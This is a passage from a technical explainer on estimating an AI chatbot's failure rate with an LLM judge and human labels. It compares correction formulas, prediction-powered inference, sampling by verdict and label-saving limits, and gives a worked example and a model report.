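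The developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the failures in the same 1,000 random answers. That count gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the corrected rate. According to the paper, even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correction is more precise for the example judge only when between about 8% and 87% of outputs fail. At a 1% failure rate, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.3% for the correction to be more precise.

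The paper also tested real judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots answered better. None of the seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to improve on using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another comparison benchmark.

The correction can make a ranking worse when there are too few labels. When GPT-4.1 was the judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena data was the validation set, the raw scores ranked all six chatbots correctly in 86% of trials, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the data as the validation set, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials and the raw scores in 61%. For two other judges, whose raw scores rarely gave the right order, the correction helped even with the smaller validation set.

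### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

The judge has already split the 10,000 answers into 585 flagged and 9,415 unflagged. The developer can estimate the number of failures in each group by taking a random sample from it, working out the share of failures in the sample and multiplying that share by the group's size.

Say people label 300 flagged and 700 unflagged answers. They find 46 failures among the flagged ones, about the number to expect. Each labelled answer in this group stands for 585 / 300 = 1.95 answers, so the group contains about 46 × 1.95 = 90 failures. Each labelled answer in the other group stands for 9,415 / 700 = 13.45. The result then depends on how many missed failures turn up among the 700:

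| Missed failures found | Chance of this result | Estimated failures in the batch | Estimated failure rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 90 | 0.90% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 103 | 1.03% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 13% | 117 | 1.17% | 0.77 |

These chances apply to the running example, where 10 of the unflagged answers are failures. One extra missed failure in the sample changes the estimated total as much as seven extra failures among the flagged answers. The sample could also easily have contained no missed failures, since it contains less than one on average.

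In nearly half of such samples, people find no missed failures, so the judge appears to catch every failure. A sample of 700 with no failures is still compatible with about 40 failures among the 9,415 unflagged answers, which would make the failure rate 1.3% and the judge's sensitivity 0.69.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search large document collections for evidence and need to know how much the search missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied samples drawn separately from the documents a search retrieved and those it did not. In one example, the search found a quarter of the relevant documents, but estimates from samples of 100 documents in each group averaged 31%.

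Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to sample fewer of the documents it did not retrieve, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a relevant one and so can make the search look better. For the example judge, a developer who labelled only 100 unflagged answers would find no missed failures about 90% of the time, and could then report perfect sensitivity. Reporting a confidence interval removes most of this incentive, because the interval gets wider as the sample gets smaller.

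With 46 failures among the flagged answers and one among the unflagged, the estimated failure rate is 1.03%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.7%. If the number of missed failures were known exactly, the upper end would be 1.3%. The interval for sensitivity is much wider, from about 0.54 to 0.97, so this design doesn't measure sensitivity any better than labeling 1,000 randomly chosen answers does.

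It does measure specificity much better. The developer knows there are exactly 585 flags and only has to estimate how many are false. Based on the labels, that number is between about 470 and 517, which gives a specificity between 0.948 and 0.953. A random sample of 1,000 answers gives a range more than five times as wide.

### What each method gets from 1,000 labels

A developer can also weight by verdict after drawing a random sample. On average, 1,000 random answers include 58 flagged ones, of which 9 are failures, and 942 unflagged ones, of which 1 is a failure. The developer multiplies each group's failure share by the number of answers in the whole batch that the judge gave that verdict, then adds the two results.

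Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared methods for random samples. They prove that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction with sensitivity and specificity. They also derive the most precise method, which for pass-or-fail verdicts amounts to weighting by verdict. Here are the standard errors for the running example, assuming a very large batch so that all the uncertainty comes from the labels:

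| Method | How the 1,000 labels are drawn | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the flag rate with sensitivity and specificity | At random | 0.81 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic form | At random | 0.69 |
| Count failures and ignore the judge | At random | 0.31 |
| Weight by verdict | At random | 0.29 |
| Weight by verdict | 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 0.17 |

The top two methods do worse than ignoring the judge because they subtract an estimate of its errors, and the example judge makes about five times as many errors as there are failures. Weighting by verdict doesn't have this problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses failure as the positive class in its formulas for the correction and the efficient method, so developers can use them without swapping sensitivity and specificity.

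The correction is still useful when the validation set comes from outside the batch being measured and has a different share of failures. A developer who can label outputs from that batch gets a more precise estimate by weighting by verdict.

The best split of 1,000 labels for estimating the failure rate is about 410 flagged and 590 unflagged, but 300 and 700 is almost as precise. To estimate a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points, a developer would need about 9,500 random labels without the judge, or about 2,600 labels with the best split. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about ten times as many labels with either method.

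If the judge also gives a confidence score, the developer can divide the unflagged answers by confidence. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed failures are among the 500 unflagged answers with the lowest confidence scores. Labelling 300 of those 500 answers and 400 of the other unflagged answers, instead of 700 unflagged answers at random, would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed failures from about 12 to 8. The developer still has to sample the answers that the judge passed with high confidence, because the judge may never detect some kinds of failure.

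### Choosing how many passes and failures to label

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a different way to divide the labels, for developers who use the correction. It splits them between true failures and true passes, whatever the judge said about them. The developer starts with a small pilot, for example 10 failures and 10 passes, to get rough values for sensitivity and specificity. With failure as the positive class, the recommended ratio is

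failures : passes ≈ q / (1 − q) × √[(1 − Se) / (1 − Sp)]

The more common class gets more labels because its error rate affects the corrected rate more. The square root shifts labels towards the class where the judge makes more mistakes. In the paper's simulations, this allocation gave narrower intervals than an equal split.

For the running example, the formula gives 81 failures and 919 passes. But it assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose flag rate is close to the true failure rate, and the example judge's flag rate is almost six times the true rate. Minimising the variance directly gives 14 failures and 986 passes.

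| Failures labelled | Passes labelled | Standard error of the corrected rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1.14 |
| 81 | 919 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 986 | 0.81 |

The approximation makes little difference here, but a balanced validation set is clearly worse. A random sample, with about 10 failures and 990 passes, is close to the best split. Adding failures to a validation set improves the estimate of sensitivity, but at a 1% failure rate it hardly improves the corrected rate, and it makes that rate less precise if it leaves fewer labels for passes.

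The developer also has to find the failures, which requires people to label outputs. Finding 81 failures by labelling outputs at random would take about 8,100 labels. Collecting them from the judge's flags would take fewer, but would make the judge's sensitivity look perfect. Failures saved from earlier tests may be easier or harder to catch than new ones. The method therefore suits developers who already have a suitable stock of labelled failures, or whose systems fail often.

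### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can help when people label a random sample. They consider every unbiased method that uses only the human labels and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − φ²)

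where φ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the running example φ² is 0.13, so the factor is 1.15. With the judge's help, 1,000 random labels are worth about as much as 1,150 without it.

When failures are rare, φ² is close to sensitivity multiplied by PPV. For the example judge, that is 0.90 × 0.154, or about 0.14. This judge reduces the number of labels needed only slightly because most of its flags are false. To cut the number tenfold, a judge would need a φ² of 0.9, which means a sensitivity and a PPV of about 95% each.

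Their main theorem shows that φ² is at most one half when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the system's failure rate and the judge is right at least half of the time. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed. When failures are rare, this is because a judge that makes more errors than there are failures raises mostly false flags, so its PPV is below one half. To get past this limit on a system that fails 1% of the time, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99% of outputs.

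The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the failure rate, the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. For example, if a system fails on 1% of its outputs and the judge is wrong on 0.1% of all outputs, the saving could be as large as a factor of 20, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can have the right flag rate and still save no human labels. Suppose people mark 2.6% of outputs as failures, and the judge flags a random 2.6%. The judge and the people agree on about 95% of outputs, and the judge's flag rate is correct. But the developer can't know that the flag rate is correct without estimating the failure rate from human labels, which takes as many labels as it would without a judge.

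Balanced accuracy sets limits on the saving, because φ² must lie between 4π(1 − π)J² and J. This range can be narrow when failures are common, but in the running example it runs from 0.03 to 0.85. The saving could then be a factor of anywhere from 1.03 to 6.7, so the developer needs to know φ itself.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for real judges on three benchmarks:

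- On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, the judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The factor was above two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, which is much weaker, and it was often well below two.
- On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged six chatbots. The factor came close to two for some of them but never reached it.
- On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

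They also had Llama 3.1 405B give a probability that each MMLU answer was right, instead of a simple verdict. This increased the saving for every model. The saving was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than the judge.

These models are now old, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many labels current judges can save. The theorems depend on how the judge's error rate compares with the failure rate, not on the model's generation, so better judges may not save more labels if the systems they judge also fail less often.

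Dorner and colleagues name several exceptions. Judging may be much easier than the task itself, or a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge. A strong judge can also help evaluate the weaker, cheaper models that developers still use. And the theorems assume that the labels come from a random sample.

The 57 subjects of MMLU were analyzed separately to see whether other sampling would help. The factor was below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but above two in 6 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

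That test divided the questions by subject. Dividing the outputs by the judge's own verdict can help much more when failures are rare. In the running example, labelling 300 flagged and 700 unflagged answers gives the same precision as labelling about 3,500 random answers without the judge. Using the judge to help choose which outputs people label therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.15 when its verdicts don't affect that choice.

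This gain depends on the judge flagging most failures. If its sensitivity were 0.40 instead of 0.90, the same split would estimate the failure rate only as precisely as about 1,140 random labels, because most failures would be among the unflagged answers.

### A model report

Here is how a developer could report the running example, using the sample in which people found one missed failure:

| Item | What the report says |
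|---|---|
| Failure | The answer states a fact that its source doesn't support. Two people label each answer and a third settles disputes. |
| Population | All 10,000 answers that the chatbot gave in one week |
| Judge | Model version and full prompt, both fixed before labelling |
| Sampling | 300 of the 585 flagged answers and 700 of the 9,415 unflagged, at random within each group; labellers didn't see the verdicts |
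| Counts in the sample | Flagged: 46 failures, 254 passes. Unflagged: 1 failure, 699 passes. |
| Counts weighted to the batch | TP 90, FN 13, FP 495, TN 9,402 |
| Answers without a verdict | None from the judge, none from the labellers |
| Flag rate | 5.85% |
| Sensitivity | 0.87 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.97) |
| Specificity | 0.950 (0.948 to 0.953) |
| **Corrected failure rate** | **1.03% (0.8% to 1.7%)** |
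| Secondary figures | Agreement 94.9%, κ = 0.25 |

Putting the flag rate and the unrounded sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula also gives 1.03%, because all the figures come from the same weighted table. Readers can use this to check the arithmetic. They can use the sample counts to recalculate the intervals and to see that the sensitivity depends on a single missed failure.

The intervals assume that the answers are independent. If several answers come from one conversation, a single misunderstanding can cause several failures or judge errors. Rao and Callison-Burch discuss the same problem for rubrics, where one mistake can affect the verdicts on several criteria for the same output, and recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole outputs instead of individual verdicts. Here the developer would resample whole conversations, keeping the weights for flagged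 and unflagged answers.

The model report follows most of Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-item checklist. It states that the verdicts are binary, reports kappa alongside agreement, gives the two-by-two table and the number of outputs without a verdict, and covers a single criterion. It also omits statistics that duplicate phi, which the checklist discourages reporting. The items on cost matrices for three or more classes and on panels of judges don't apply.

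When failures are rare, people or the judge may give every output the same label. The checklist's rule for this case is to report the counts and mark the undefined scores as "NA", instead of dropping the criterion or entering zero. A developer whose sample contains no failures should also report that count, with an upper limit for the failure rate. For a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.3%.

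The checklist covers agreement statistics, so it includes neither a corrected failure rate nor a method for weighting a sample selected by the judge's verdict. A developer could follow all eleven items and still publish the unweighted table for the 1,000 labelled answers. Correcting the 5.85% flag rate with that table's sensitivity and specificity would give a failure rate below zero. When a developer selects outputs by verdict, the report therefore needs the total number of outputs with each verdict as well as the four counts.
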